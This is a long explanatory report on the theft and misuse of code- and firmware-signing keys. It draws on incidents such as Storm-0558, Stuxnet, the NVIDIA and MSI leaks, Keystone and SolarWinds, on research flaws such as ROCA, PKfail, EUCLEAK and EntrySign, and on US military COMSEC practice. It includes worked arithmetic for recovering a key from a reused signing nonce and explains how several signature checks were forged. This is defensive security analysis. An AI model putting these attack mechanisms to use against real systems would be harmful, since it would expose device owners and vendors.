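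Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to recognise that the tokens were forged. Revoking the key was then easy, because Microsoft's own servers did the checking. The hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggests that the revocation worked. Revoking the key also helped the investigation, because no genuine system used it any longer and every further attempt to use it therefore came from the hackers.

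The board found that other cloud providers already had defences that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so a forged credential with a valid signature still fails if it has no entry there. The board also recommended that providers replace keys automatically and often, log all access to each key, and keep those logs for at least two years after the key expires.

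Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its login keys to HSMs and replaces them automatically. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that the company had also moved about 95% of its business-login signing machines to a service that protects data in memory. These changes address the routes Microsoft suspects the hackers used, but nobody can confirm that they close the actual one.

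### Old certificates that still worked

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its drivers, which ran in the Windows kernel, had valid signatures made with keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. Both had offices in the same science park, which led to speculation about a burglary or an insider, but no public investigation has established how the attackers got the keys.

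The malware's oldest known signed driver dates from January 2010, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered the malware in June. The CA revoked Realtek's certificate in July, but this did not stop the attackers, who also had JMicron's key. Within a day of the revocation, researchers found a driver signed with that second key.

A stolen signing key can still be dangerous after its certificate expires. In early 2022, the gang Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the first 20 gigabytes the gang published included two code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. The gang also had the private keys, and malware with NVIDIA's signature soon appeared.

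Windows accepted the older certificate because of an exception for old drivers, which Microsoft presumably made to keep old hardware working. Microsoft's policy, quoted in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), allows drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Newer versions of Windows 10 with Secure Boot were stricter, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, but some of Windows' checks ignored both expiry and revocation. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) relayed advice that administrators write their own rules to block files signed with the certificates.

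These keys signed Windows drivers and programs. None of these accounts mentions a leak of the keys that sign firmware for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA could easily have avoided this part of the damage by destroying both secret keys once the certificates had expired. Microsoft's 2016 key was also no longer needed.

### MSI and keys in a partner's hands

Intel and a computer's owner both depend on the equipment maker to guard its Boot Guard key. MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, kept its keys in its source code. In spring 2023, a gang called Money Message took 1.5 terabytes of MSI's data and demanded $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The gang began publishing the data when MSI did not pay.

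Binarly sells firmware security tools. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts 57 products affected by leaked firmware-signing keys and 166 affected by leaked Boot Guard keys. Help Net Security gives the Boot Guard figure as 116.

MSI can use a new Boot Guard key in new models, but old machines have a hash of the leaked key's public half in their fuses and will accept that key for as long as they run. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) describes a test in which researchers signed altered firmware with the leaked key and an MSI computer accepted it. An attacker still has to get the firmware onto the machine. The other leaked keys made this easier because they could sign firmware updates that anyone with administrator rights can install.

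Binarly also examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had added malicious code. But owners can no longer rely on Boot Guard to reject malicious code from other sources.

Some leaked keys also worked on other companies' products. Binarly found that a key from the MSI leak, which can unlock debugging features, was in use on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers. Intel said this kind of sharing happened because some companies had shipped products with the example keys from its reference code. A break-in at MSI could therefore expose buyers of those devices even if they owned nothing made by MSI.

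The extent of the damage is disputed. Binarly had listed Supermicro among the affected vendors, but Supermicro told PC Gamer that its products were not affected, and PC Gamer added the statement to *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*. Intel wrote in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59* that, to its knowledge, none of its own production signing keys had leaked. This is compatible with Binarly's main finding, which concerns equipment makers' keys rather than Intel's.

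*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes leaks similar to MSI's at two other manufacturers. Keys from LCFC, which made Lenovo computers, appeared online in 2022 along with firmware source code. In 2025 the laptop maker Clevo leaked its own Boot Guard keys by including them in a firmware update package. One reason for such carelessness, according to Binarly, is that most of the tools for creating these keys read the secret key from an ordinary file by default. A company that follows this default will have a copy of the key on a developer's disk, and perhaps soon in its source code.

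### Keystone's key in every wallet

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to a person's cryptocurrency. Buyers worry about counterfeits, so Keystone put a secret authentication key in each wallet. The owner scans a code from Keystone's website, the wallet decrypts it with the authentication key, and the owner types the result into the site. A correct result is supposed to prove that the wallet is genuine.

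On 20 October 2026, Keystone detected an intruder who had exploited a flaw in a third-party monitoring tool on Keystone's website. Harrison (2026), in *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*, reports that Keystone confirmed the theft of customers' shipping details on 24 October, about 18 hours after a customer described a scam call that used those details. Keystone disclosed the loss of the authentication key two days later.

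The wallets keep the key in memory that can be written only once. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), Keystone will destroy all 18,835 unsold wallets that contain the old key and give new ones a different key. It cannot replace the key in wallets that customers already have. Those wallets still protect their owners' money because the key plays no part in transactions, but a counterfeit could now pass the same verification test.

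Keystone says that a wallet delivered before 20 October can be trusted if it passes the check. However, Keystone noticed the intruder on that date and has not said when the intruder got in. A counterfeit made between the break-in and 20 October would also pass. The risk is probably small, since Keystone has reported no counterfeits and a thief would have had little time to build and deliver them if the break-in happened shortly before that date.

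Keystone's main mistake was using the same key in so many wallets. Its choice of write-once memory mattered less. If each wallet had had its own key and a certificate from the factory, as chips with Caliptra do, a thief who copied one wallet's key could have imitated only that wallet. Keystone would have had to guard the factory's certificate-signing key instead.

### SolarWinds and the genuine pipeline

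The SolarWinds attack is the best-known example of a compromised build getting a valid signature. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put malware on the company's build server. When the server compiled Orion, the malware replaced one source file and afterwards restored the original, so developers looking at the code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the compromised build as usual.

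From March 2020, up to 18,000 customers received a version containing a backdoor. The intruders used it against a much smaller number, including about nine US federal agencies. In some of these networks they also stole keys that sign login tokens, which let them forge tokens as Storm-0558 later did to access Microsoft's email. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, uncovered the attack in December while investigating its own break-in.

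Revoking SolarWinds' certificate immediately would also have affected the safe releases, so the company first signed new copies with another certificate, and the CA revoked the old one in March 2021. As at DigiNotar, the intruders made the company's own systems do the signing. Nobody at SolarWinds meant to approve the altered code, whereas Microsoft knowingly signed the vulnerable boot loaders.

### Whether an HSM would have helped

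None of the six cases is known to have involved extracting a key from a certified HSM in service. MSI's keys were in source code, and NVIDIA's were among stolen files. Under Microsoft's crash-dump theory, its key was in an ordinary program's memory, and the company announced its move to HSMs only afterwards, so the key was probably not in an HSM either. The SolarWinds attackers did not need the key. How the keys were stored in the Stuxnet and Keystone cases is unknown, so either case could have involved an undisclosed HSM failure.

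Attackers could in principle extract keys from an HSM. In 2019, two researchers from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger showed at the Black Hat security conference that they could remotely extract all the secrets from an HSM whose manufacturer supplied large banks and cloud providers. They did this in a laboratory and reported the flaws to the manufacturer. Because HSMs can be broken, the six cases suggest only that attackers usually have easier options.

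An HSM would probably have kept MSI's and NVIDIA's keys out of the published files, although the intruders might have been able to request signatures while they had access. At Microsoft, an HSM would have prevented the suspected theft from memory but would not have corrected the faulty check. At Keystone, it could have protected the company's copy of the key but not the copies that customers held.

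### Why public cases miss quiet theft

The cases became public in two main ways. Criminals published NVIDIA's and MSI's keys because they wanted money or attention. Someone other than the key's owner first discovered each of the three cases attributed to states (Stuxnet, SolarWinds and Storm-0558) by noticing attacks on computers or mailboxes.

A state that stole a firmware key could avoid both kinds of exposure. It would have no reason to publish the key, and if it used forged firmware only on chips in its own data centres, no victim could notice. According to Microsoft, even Storm-0558, which had to attack other people's accounts, seems to have limited its targets partly to avoid detection. The State Department detected the intrusion, but might have missed it with a cheaper licence.

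States have also long sought keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board connects Storm-0558 to a group that broke into Google and other companies in 2009 and tried to learn how they managed the keys behind their login systems. It also connects the group to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. Human spies can stay hidden even longer. John Walker sold US Navy cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years.

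The public record therefore cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody publishes the total number of thefts, including secret ones, or the number of keys in use. Suppose that five thefts became public in ten years. If companies had 10,000 comparable keys and every theft became public, a given key would be stolen on average once every 20,000 years. If they had 1,000 keys and only one theft in ten became public, it would be stolen once every 200 years, a rate 100 times as high.

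## Research on faulty key generation and signature checking

Researchers who buy and test products can find flaws that never appear in incident reports. Since 2008 they have found serious faults in how products generate keys and make and check signatures, and some of these products held high-level security certificates.

| Flaw and year of disclosure | How long it stood | Products affected | Certification passed | Repair for products in use |
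|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian OpenSSL, predictable keys (2008) | About 20 months | Debian, Ubuntu and related systems | None known | Software update and new keys |
| PlayStation 3, repeated random number (2010) | About four years | More than 40 million consoles | None known | Only partial |
| ROCA, guessable RSA keys (2017) | At least five years | At least tens of millions of devices | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | Usually not in the chip, but owners can import sound keys |
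| Ledger's HSM study (2019) | Unclear | One HSM model | Unclear | Fixes from the manufacturer |
| PKfail, test keys in PCs (2024) | 12 years | Almost 850 models | None known | Firmware update or new platform key |
| EUCLEAK, key leaking through timing (2024) | More than 14 years | Infineon security chips that use its own library | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | Usually none |
| EntrySign, forged AMD microcode (2025) | About seven years | Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors | Unclear | Firmware update that must load at every start |
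| Sigstore, one signature for every file (2026) | At most about five years | Signing and checking software in three languages | None known | Software update |

### Keys drawn from too small a set

In September 2006, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, because a testing tool had flagged them. The lines fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without them, almost the only input that varied was the number the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. The library could therefore produce at most that many different keys of a given kind and length on a given type of computer.

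Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the fault, and Debian announced it in May 2008. Researchers soon generated complete lists of the weak keys. Owners could check their keys against these lists, and attackers could use them to look up the matching private keys. An update fixed the library, but owners still had to replace every key they had made with the faulty version, including any they had copied to other systems.

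ROCA was harder to find because it was inside secure chips from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of such chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues describe it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). They could not see the chips' code, so they had cards and tokens generate large numbers of RSA keys, exported the keys and looked for statistical patterns. Every prime turned out to have the form

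p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, and only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but only 99 of them are unpredictable.

A small example shows how the public key reveals the pattern. If M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, powers of 65537 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210, while ordinary large primes can leave 48. The primes 227 and 293 each leave one of those 12, and so does their product, 66,511, which leaves 151. A quarter of sound keys would match the pattern by chance in this example, but for a real 512-bit key the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴, so anyone can recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds.

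The pattern also makes it much easier to find the primes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or about $40,000 of rented computing, and half that on average. An attacker could divide the work among thousands of machines. The researchers announced the flaw two weeks before publishing their method, but the delay gave limited protection. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) treat the episode as a case study of how quickly someone can develop an attack from a partial disclosure.

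Nemec and colleagues also searched collections of public keys. About 55% of the keys in a random sample of Estonian identity cards were vulnerable, as were the security chips in 10 of 41 laptop models. On GitHub, 447 developer keys had the pattern, and some of them gave access to very popular projects. The researchers found no vulnerable keys belonging to certificate authorities that browsers trusted, or to 1,080 leading Android apps and games.

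### Test keys in finished PCs

The platform keys behind PKfail were not easy to guess, but AMI had generated them instead of the computer makers that used them. AMI included them as test keys in the sample code it gave to computer makers, expecting the makers to substitute their own. Many did not, even though the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted platform key in more than 10% of them. There were 22 such keys, and a single key could appear in both gaming laptops and servers. Someone at a firmware company had published the secret half of one key on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. The file stayed public for at least four months.

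Someone with the secret half of a PC's platform key and administrator rights can add their own code to the list of programs that may run at startup. Binarly demonstrated this on a Gigabyte computer running Linux and Windows 11.

The problem had been public since 2016. The number of vulnerable images fell from 2017 to 2020, then rose again. A firmware distribution service began searching for the warning words in 2019, but its search missed keys stored in compressed form.

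Binarly's own collection might not be typical of PCs in use, but the company got a similar result when it invited people to upload firmware. By September 2024, 791 of the 10,095 uploaded images had an untrusted key (Binarly, 2024). That is 7.8%, although Binarly gives 8.5% because it divided by the number of safe images. The uploads included firmware from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. They also included 61 images with test keys from another supplier, Insyde, according to conference slides titled *PKfail*. Binarly's first report had suggested that Insyde's products had largely avoided the problem since 2013.

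### One random number used twice

Even a well-made and well-guarded key can leak through its signatures. To sign with an elliptic-curve key, the signer picks a new secret number k each time. The signature has two parts. The first, r, depends only on k and published values. The second is

s = (z + r × d) / k mod n

where z is the hash of the file, d is the secret key and n is a published number. If the signer uses the same k for two files, anyone with both signatures can calculate d.

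For example, suppose that n is 101, r is 10, and two files have the hashes 5 and 40. Their signatures have s values of 48 and 53. Because r is the same in both, an observer knows that k is too, and can write

48k = 5 + 10d and 53k = 40 + 10d (mod 101)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes d and gives k = (5 − 40) / (48 − 53) = 7. The secret key is then d = (48 × 7 − 5) / 10 = 331 / 10. Because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, d is the number that, multiplied by 10, leaves the same remainder as 331. That number is 23, since 230 and 331 both leave 28.

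Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which ran only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow compared signatures on Sony's files and found that r never changed. The group could then calculate signing keys without breaking into Sony. An HSM would not have protected the keys if it had used the same k every time.

Signers can avoid the problem by calculating k from the secret key and the file, a method NIST's signature standard now allows. Debian's flaw had created a similar danger because it let attackers guess k. Some keys made elsewhere became unsafe if their owners used them to sign on an affected Debian computer.

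### A key that leaks through timing

The formula for s requires the chip to divide by k. In Infineon's library, the time this division took depended slightly on the number involved. Roche (2024) used this timing difference in *EUCLEAK* to extract keys from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites.

Roche first studied a programmable smartcard with an Infineon chip similar to the YubiKey's, using a probe to record the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon had tried to disguise k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short. After working out the method on the card, Roche confirmed that it worked on the YubiKey and observed the same leak in two newer Infineon products.

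An attacker would need the device for only a few minutes but would have to open its case. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, though Roche thought more work could reduce that to less than one. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the cost of the equipment at €11,000. The research was much harder. It took two years with long breaks, and Roche abandoned it in 2023 before starting again. NCC Group later reproduced the attack, as Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

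### Checks that accepted forgeries

The EntrySign vulnerability let researchers forge updates to AMD's microcode without stealing AMD's signing key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes an explanation from the Google researchers who found it. AMD's processors needed a hash function to check both the public key that arrives with an update and the update itself, but AMD used CMAC, which is designed for a different purpose.

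CMAC calculates a short code from a file and a secret key, so that people without the key cannot alter the file unnoticed. Someone who has the key, however, can follow the calculation, change one part of the file and adjust another so that the code stays the same. Since every AMD processor needed the CMAC key to check updates, extracting it from one was enough to attack all the others that shared it.

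The researchers extracted the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as an example key from a NIST publication. AMD had used it until at least Zen 4. With the key, they could make a new public key that the processor accepted as AMD's, or a forged update that matched a genuine signature.

The example key was embarrassing but not the main fault. In another message in the same discussion, a writer signing as Alexander argues that any fixed key would have led to the same result, because the researchers had the key before they recognised it. The example key did make the attack easier for anyone who thought to try it, because it was published.

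An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to exploit EntrySign. AMD warns that such an attacker could defeat the feature that protects a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the server. Google reported the flaw in September 2024 and disclosed it in February 2025. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025.

The Sigstore flaw also came from combining parts that each worked properly. Sigstore is a free system for signing software without long-lived keys. A developer logs in, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs a file and discards the key. A timestamp or public log entry later proves that the developer signed the file before the certificate expired.

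Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a special point on the elliptic curve as a public key. The signature check multiplies the public key by a number calculated from the file, but this point behaves like zero, so the result is the same for every file and one fixed signature is valid for all of them. Because the signature never changes, an attacker can also reuse its old timestamp. Someone who stole a single login token could get one certificate and sign new files with it indefinitely.

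Chainguard, a software security company, found the flaw with an AI system that tests running software. The system repeated each suspected attack in a clean environment, and an engineer reviewed the result. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's developers fixed it the same day. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48758* describes another 2026 Sigstore flaw, which let someone change the stated type of a signed file without invalidating the signature.

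### Attacks on HSMs

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the HSM that its researchers broke in 2019. Ledger did not name the manufacturer. In a competitor's response, *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* (2019), Surdhar notes that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger, and explains that the attack came through PKCS#11, a standard interface that programs use to send requests to an HSM.

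Some of the attacks did not require a login, so controls on who could use the keys would not have stopped them. The researchers also found a flaw in how the HSM checked its own firmware. This flaw let them install altered firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates, according to the talk summary in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*. The backdoor could therefore remain in a compromised HSM even after its owner installed the manufacturer's fix.

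According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, EUCLEAK may also affect the YubiHSM 2, a small and inexpensive HSM, depending on how its owner uses it. EUCLEAK requires physical access, whereas Ledger's attack worked remotely. Neither result shows how many other HSM models have comparable flaws.

### Why certification missed flaws

The ROCA keys were valid RSA keys, so a test that only checked whether signatures worked would have passed them. Nemec and colleagues say that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. They think the library built primes this way mainly for speed, but add that FIPS 140-2 requires primes with certain properties, which can be another reason to build them from parts instead of choosing them at random. The FIPS requirement, which was meant to make keys stronger, may therefore have encouraged a riskier design.

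Evaluators can miss a flaw even when they have the source code. Roche says that Common Criteria laboratories can see the code, yet about 80 evaluations missed the timing leak. Many of these evaluations re-examined the same chip or a closely related one, so they were not 80 independent searches. Evaluators may also have caught other flaws before the products went on sale, and the public would never hear about those. The missed flaws show that a certified product can have a fatal weakness, but not how much more common such weaknesses would be without certification.

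### From a flaw to an attack

A successful laboratory attack is weak evidence of how often anyone exploits the flaw. PlayStation owners did use the leaked keys to run unauthorised software and pirated games. Estonia blocked its vulnerable identity cards in November 2017 and replaced their certificates. Officials had seen no evidence of misuse, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). That is reassuring, but misuse could have gone unnoticed because an attacker can calculate a ROCA key on their own computers and the forged signatures look genuine.

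The danger also depends on who the attacker is. EUCLEAK received only a medium severity rating, and Roche advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages. The same flaw would be much more serious in a device that held a valuable firmware key if a state could get physical access to it for a few minutes. The $40,000 cost of a ROCA attack would also be trivial for a state seeking such a key.

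### Which flaws software can repair

Software updates could fully correct the faulty code in Debian's OpenSSL and Sigstore. PC owners can also remove a test platform key by installing new firmware or, as Hatleback and colleagues explain, replace it using a tool from Microsoft and its partners.

Flaws in read-only code are much harder to correct. Most chips with the ROCA or EUCLEAK flaw will keep it until their owners replace them, as will iPhones with the checkm8 flaw. Sony could change the keys for later PlayStation software, but consoles already sold had an early loader that no update could replace. Owners can sometimes avoid the faulty function. For example, someone with a chip affected by ROCA can generate a key elsewhere and import it, though the key then exists outside the chip for a time.

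EntrySign falls between these two groups. The faulty check is in the processor's ROM, but AMD can replace it with a better one each time the computer starts. The processor returns to its factory microcode whenever it restarts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*, so the fix must load before an attacker can act. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new boot firmware from the computer's maker. Without that firmware, the processor cannot accept updates in AMD's new format, so the machine also misses later microcode fixes.

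AMD lets cloud customers check remotely whether a server has the fix. Each processor signs a report with a key calculated from its firmware versions and a secret stored in its fuses, so changing a firmware version changes the key. AMD certifies these keys through a chain that starts with a root key kept in HSMs, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers broke this system on Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors, using only software. The attack exploited another faulty check. Milan's signature covers the encrypted firmware file but not the decrypted code, so an attacker who can interfere with the decryption can change the code without invalidating the signature. The researchers used this to extract the secret from which the processor calculates its reporting keys. With that secret, a server's owner could run outdated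 firmware and still produce a valid report that it was up to date, without using AMD's root key.

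## How the US government guards its own cryptographic keys

The US military has spent decades guarding keys that foreign states want to steal, which it calls communications security (COMSEC). It publishes many of its rules. Most COMSEC keys encrypt messages rather than sign code, so only some of the controls suit a firmware-signing key.

CNSS, the committee that sets policy for national security systems, requires every department that holds keys for these systems to put all of them into a formal control system. The NSA approves the equipment. According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), a commercial device certified to FIPS 140 level 2 is good enough for payroll records, but classified information needs an NSA-approved solution.

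### One key from creation to destruction

Suppose that an Army brigade needs a new key for a radio network. Every radio on the network uses the same secret key, and anyone who has it can read the messages. The Army's manual describes a route like this:

1. The officer responsible for the network decides how many copies it needs and when the key takes effect and expires. The brigade's account manager orders the key through an online system.
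2. An NSA facility in Maryland, at Fort Meade or Finksburg, generates the key and sends it to the brigade's account in encrypted form.
3. The account manager receives it on a workstation attached to a key processor, which does the encryption and decryption. The processor works only with a physical ignition key, and it erases its secrets if someone removes the cover.
4. The manager wraps the radio key under a transfer key and loads it into a handheld fill device. The person who takes custody of the key signs for it.
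5. An operator connects the fill device to each radio and loads the key.
6. When a new key replaces this one, the brigade must destroy every unencrypted copy within 12 hours. If the key is Top Secret, two cleared people must carry out the destruction together.

The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) replaces the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS), according to *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. EKMS already gave most accounts a workstation and a key processor. KMI adds online ordering and can send keys over a network directly to some devices. The U.S. Army began moving its accounts to KMI in the 2012 budget year, and the NSA authorised full deployment of the system's second version in November 2019, DOT&E reports.

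KMI also supplies message-signing keys, the nearest equivalent to firmware-signing keys. But the public manuals mostly describe encryption keys, so they are a poor guide to how the government guards the keys that sign its own software.

### Rules for people, safes and records

The rules make named people responsible for each key. A commander appoints the account manager, who must have a security clearance and complete two courses. An account with Top Secret keys must have a manager and at least three alternates. Staff with access to the most sensitive material must agree to random polygraph tests. The Army requires someone with no other role in the system to archive the workstation's logs. This avoids the weakness at IBM, where the signing server's administrator could alter the logs.

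Key material on paper or other physical media has a name, an edition and usually a serial number. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) gives the example of USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial 18. For the most closely tracked items, a central office follows each serial number from production to destruction, and everyone who hands over an item gets a receipt. Army account managers count these items every six months and compare their count with the central office's records.

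*Two-Person Integrity*, from a Navy training manual, explains how the services prevent anyone from being alone with sensitive keys. Two authorised people must be present whenever the keys are handled. The keys are kept in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* applies two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. A commercial quorum is similar, but it is often required only for using a key, not for all handling of the equipment.

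An inspection checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025) requires staff to keep any device that contains a key in an approved safe, vault or secure room. If a device is kept elsewhere, they must remove the key and lock it away separately whenever no cleared person is watching the device.

Keys are also short-lived. A transfer key usually lasts three months on a large network and a year on a small one. If anything goes wrong before then, the Navy requires an immediate report so the responsible officer can decide whether to treat the key as compromised. People who break the Navy's rules can be prosecuted under the espionage laws.

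The Army inspects each account every 24 months. Inspectors count the material and examine the safes, the records and the results of the previous inspection. They normally give about 45 days' notice, which is long enough to tidy up neglected paperwork, but they can also arrive unannounced. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-3E* (2017) has separate inspection guides for account managers, users and vaults.

### How John Walker copied the Navy's keys

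John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key material to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he began in October 1967, when he was short of money and copied a list of the next month's settings for a cipher machine at the Navy's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. The next day he drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy.

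Walker had excellent performance reports and had passed a psychological evaluation for people with access to nuclear weapons. As an official courier, he could carry documents out of the headquarters and photograph them in his quarters. He left the film at agreed hiding places, at first about twice a year, and collected cash and instructions. He forged the papers when his security clearance was due for renewal.

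Expired keys were the easiest to copy. Walker had up to 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, so he copied the key cards before destroying them as the rules required. An expired key was still valuable because the Soviets could record encrypted messages and read them months later. They also needed the cipher machine, and probably got one in January 1968, when North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo*. Frequent key changes did not stop Walker, since he could copy each new key.

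An inventory could not reveal that a key had been copied. If Walker photographed serial 18 and put it back, the next count would find it in the safe, and the destruction record would show that he had destroyed it. Heath's *An Analysis of the Systemic Security Weaknesses...* (2005), a US Army major's master's thesis on how the Navy sent orders to its ships, found that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory. Too many people had access to the keys, and background investigations were cursory and often late. According to the abstract in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent a rogue insider.

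Walker worked alone until 1975, when his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, joined him. Walker retired from the Navy the following year and passed on what Whitworth collected. Later he recruited his brother and his son.

The operation ended because his former wife, Barbara Walker, reported it to the FBI in November 1984. She had known about the spying since its first year. The agent who interviewed her noticed that she had been drinking and recommended no further action. A supervisor found the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to the Norfolk office. The FBI arrested John Walker on 20 May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents at a hiding place.

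No inventory or inspection had exposed Walker. The NSA did not know about him, although it had learnt that the KGB had a unit for recruiting foreign code clerks, and an internal study had concluded that keys were highly vulnerable.

The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says the Walker spy ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. The number of messages the Soviets read is much less clear. A KGB defector claimed that thousands of people had decrypted more than a million messages, but a Russian source later said that only 25 people did this work.

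### What the Navy and the NSA changed

The Walker case led to a 1988 decision to put more emphasis on two-person control. This would have made Walker's first eight years of spying much harder, because he would have needed an accomplice in the same room. It gives less protection against someone who can recruit colleagues, as Walker eventually did.

The NSA also extended polygraph tests for people with access to keys and sped up the move to electronic keys. The Navy divided its communications into smaller networks so that one stolen key would expose fewer messages.

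Encryption protects electronic keys from copying more directly than a second person does. In benign fill, the key stays encrypted, or "wrapped", on its way to the radio. According to DOT&E, only the device that wrapped the key and the receiving unit have the wrapping key. An account manager therefore has no readable key to photograph. The protection is incomplete because the Army still lets account managers output unencrypted keys when a mission critically needs them.

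### What audits and tests have found since

The results of COMSEC inspections are harder to find than the rules. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-3D*, an earlier edition of its audit manual, has a section on the "Privileged Nature of Audit Reports", which suggests that the Navy does not publish most findings.

The Pentagon's inspector general found that European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command, and the Defense Information Systems Agency did not keep accurate inventories of their classified mobile devices, according to Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). These inventories did not cover keys, so the findings do not show how well COMSEC accounts perform, but they do show that military units can fail at basic record-keeping even for classified equipment.

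Tests of KMI give more direct evidence about the system, though not about the people who run the accounts. In 2015, 69 users took part in a trial and a retest, according to DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2*. DOT&E judged KMI effective, with some problems, but "not operationally suitable". The Pentagon allowed a limited deployment anyway and told the NSA and the services to deal with the problems.

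New features failed another test in 2018, and DOT&E reports that a serious fault halted the planned move of NATO accounts to KMI. In 2019, after repairs, DOT&E found the system effective, suitable and secure. It later warned that the NSA's test system was not set up like the live one, so testers might miss faults before a release.

The government classifies KMI's software and the results of KMI's 2015 cybersecurity tests. The Navy's manual leaves out the rules for its sealed authentication material, which are in a separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

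### Which controls suit a firmware key

A COMSEC key has to reach every radio on a network, so many people may handle it, but the military can replace it quickly. A firmware root key can stay in an HSM, except for its backups, and a small team can manage it. But chips may rely on it for as long as they work.

Someone who copies an encryption key can read the messages it protected, including any recorded before the theft, whereas someone who copies a firmware key can sign new code until the chips reject that key. For a chipmaker, therefore, preventing the first theft matters more than limiting how much one key protects.

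| COMSEC control | Does it suit a firmware key? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present whenever anyone handles key equipment | Yes, if people approve each release | Delay when one of them is unavailable |
| A named manager and trained alternates | Yes | Four trained people, on the Top Secret model |
| A separate keeper of the logs | Yes | One more person, who can have no other key duties |
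| A count of HSMs, backups and credentials every six months | Yes | Some staff time twice a year |
| Witnessed destruction of old keys | Yes | Little, if the company knows where every copy is |
| Compulsory incident reports and outside inspections | Only if a customer or regulator demands them | Inspectors' fees and possible lost sales |
| Frequent replacement | For intermediate keys, but rarely for the root | An update on every device, if the chip itself stores the key |
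| Clearances, polygraphs and espionage laws | Mostly not | A company cannot provide these by itself |

Two-person signing would take little staff time at most chipmakers. If a company made 360 production signatures a year and each took two people half an hour, they would spend 360 hours a year on signing, about a fifth of one full-time job.

Signing urgent fixes immediately costs more, because a company would need two people on duty day and night. That is 336 staff hours a week, which takes at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. The company could instead keep people on call and accept that an urgent fix might wait an hour or two.

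Frequent replacement does not suit keys stored in a chip's fuses. A Caliptra chip maker that replaced its key every quarter, as the Army does with some transfer keys, would use up a list of four elliptic-curve keys in a year.

Some of the simplest controls would have helped in the commercial cases. For example, NVIDIA could have destroyed its expired signing keys in front of witnesses. An inventory would have helped MSI less, because counting known keys does not find a forgotten copy in the source code.

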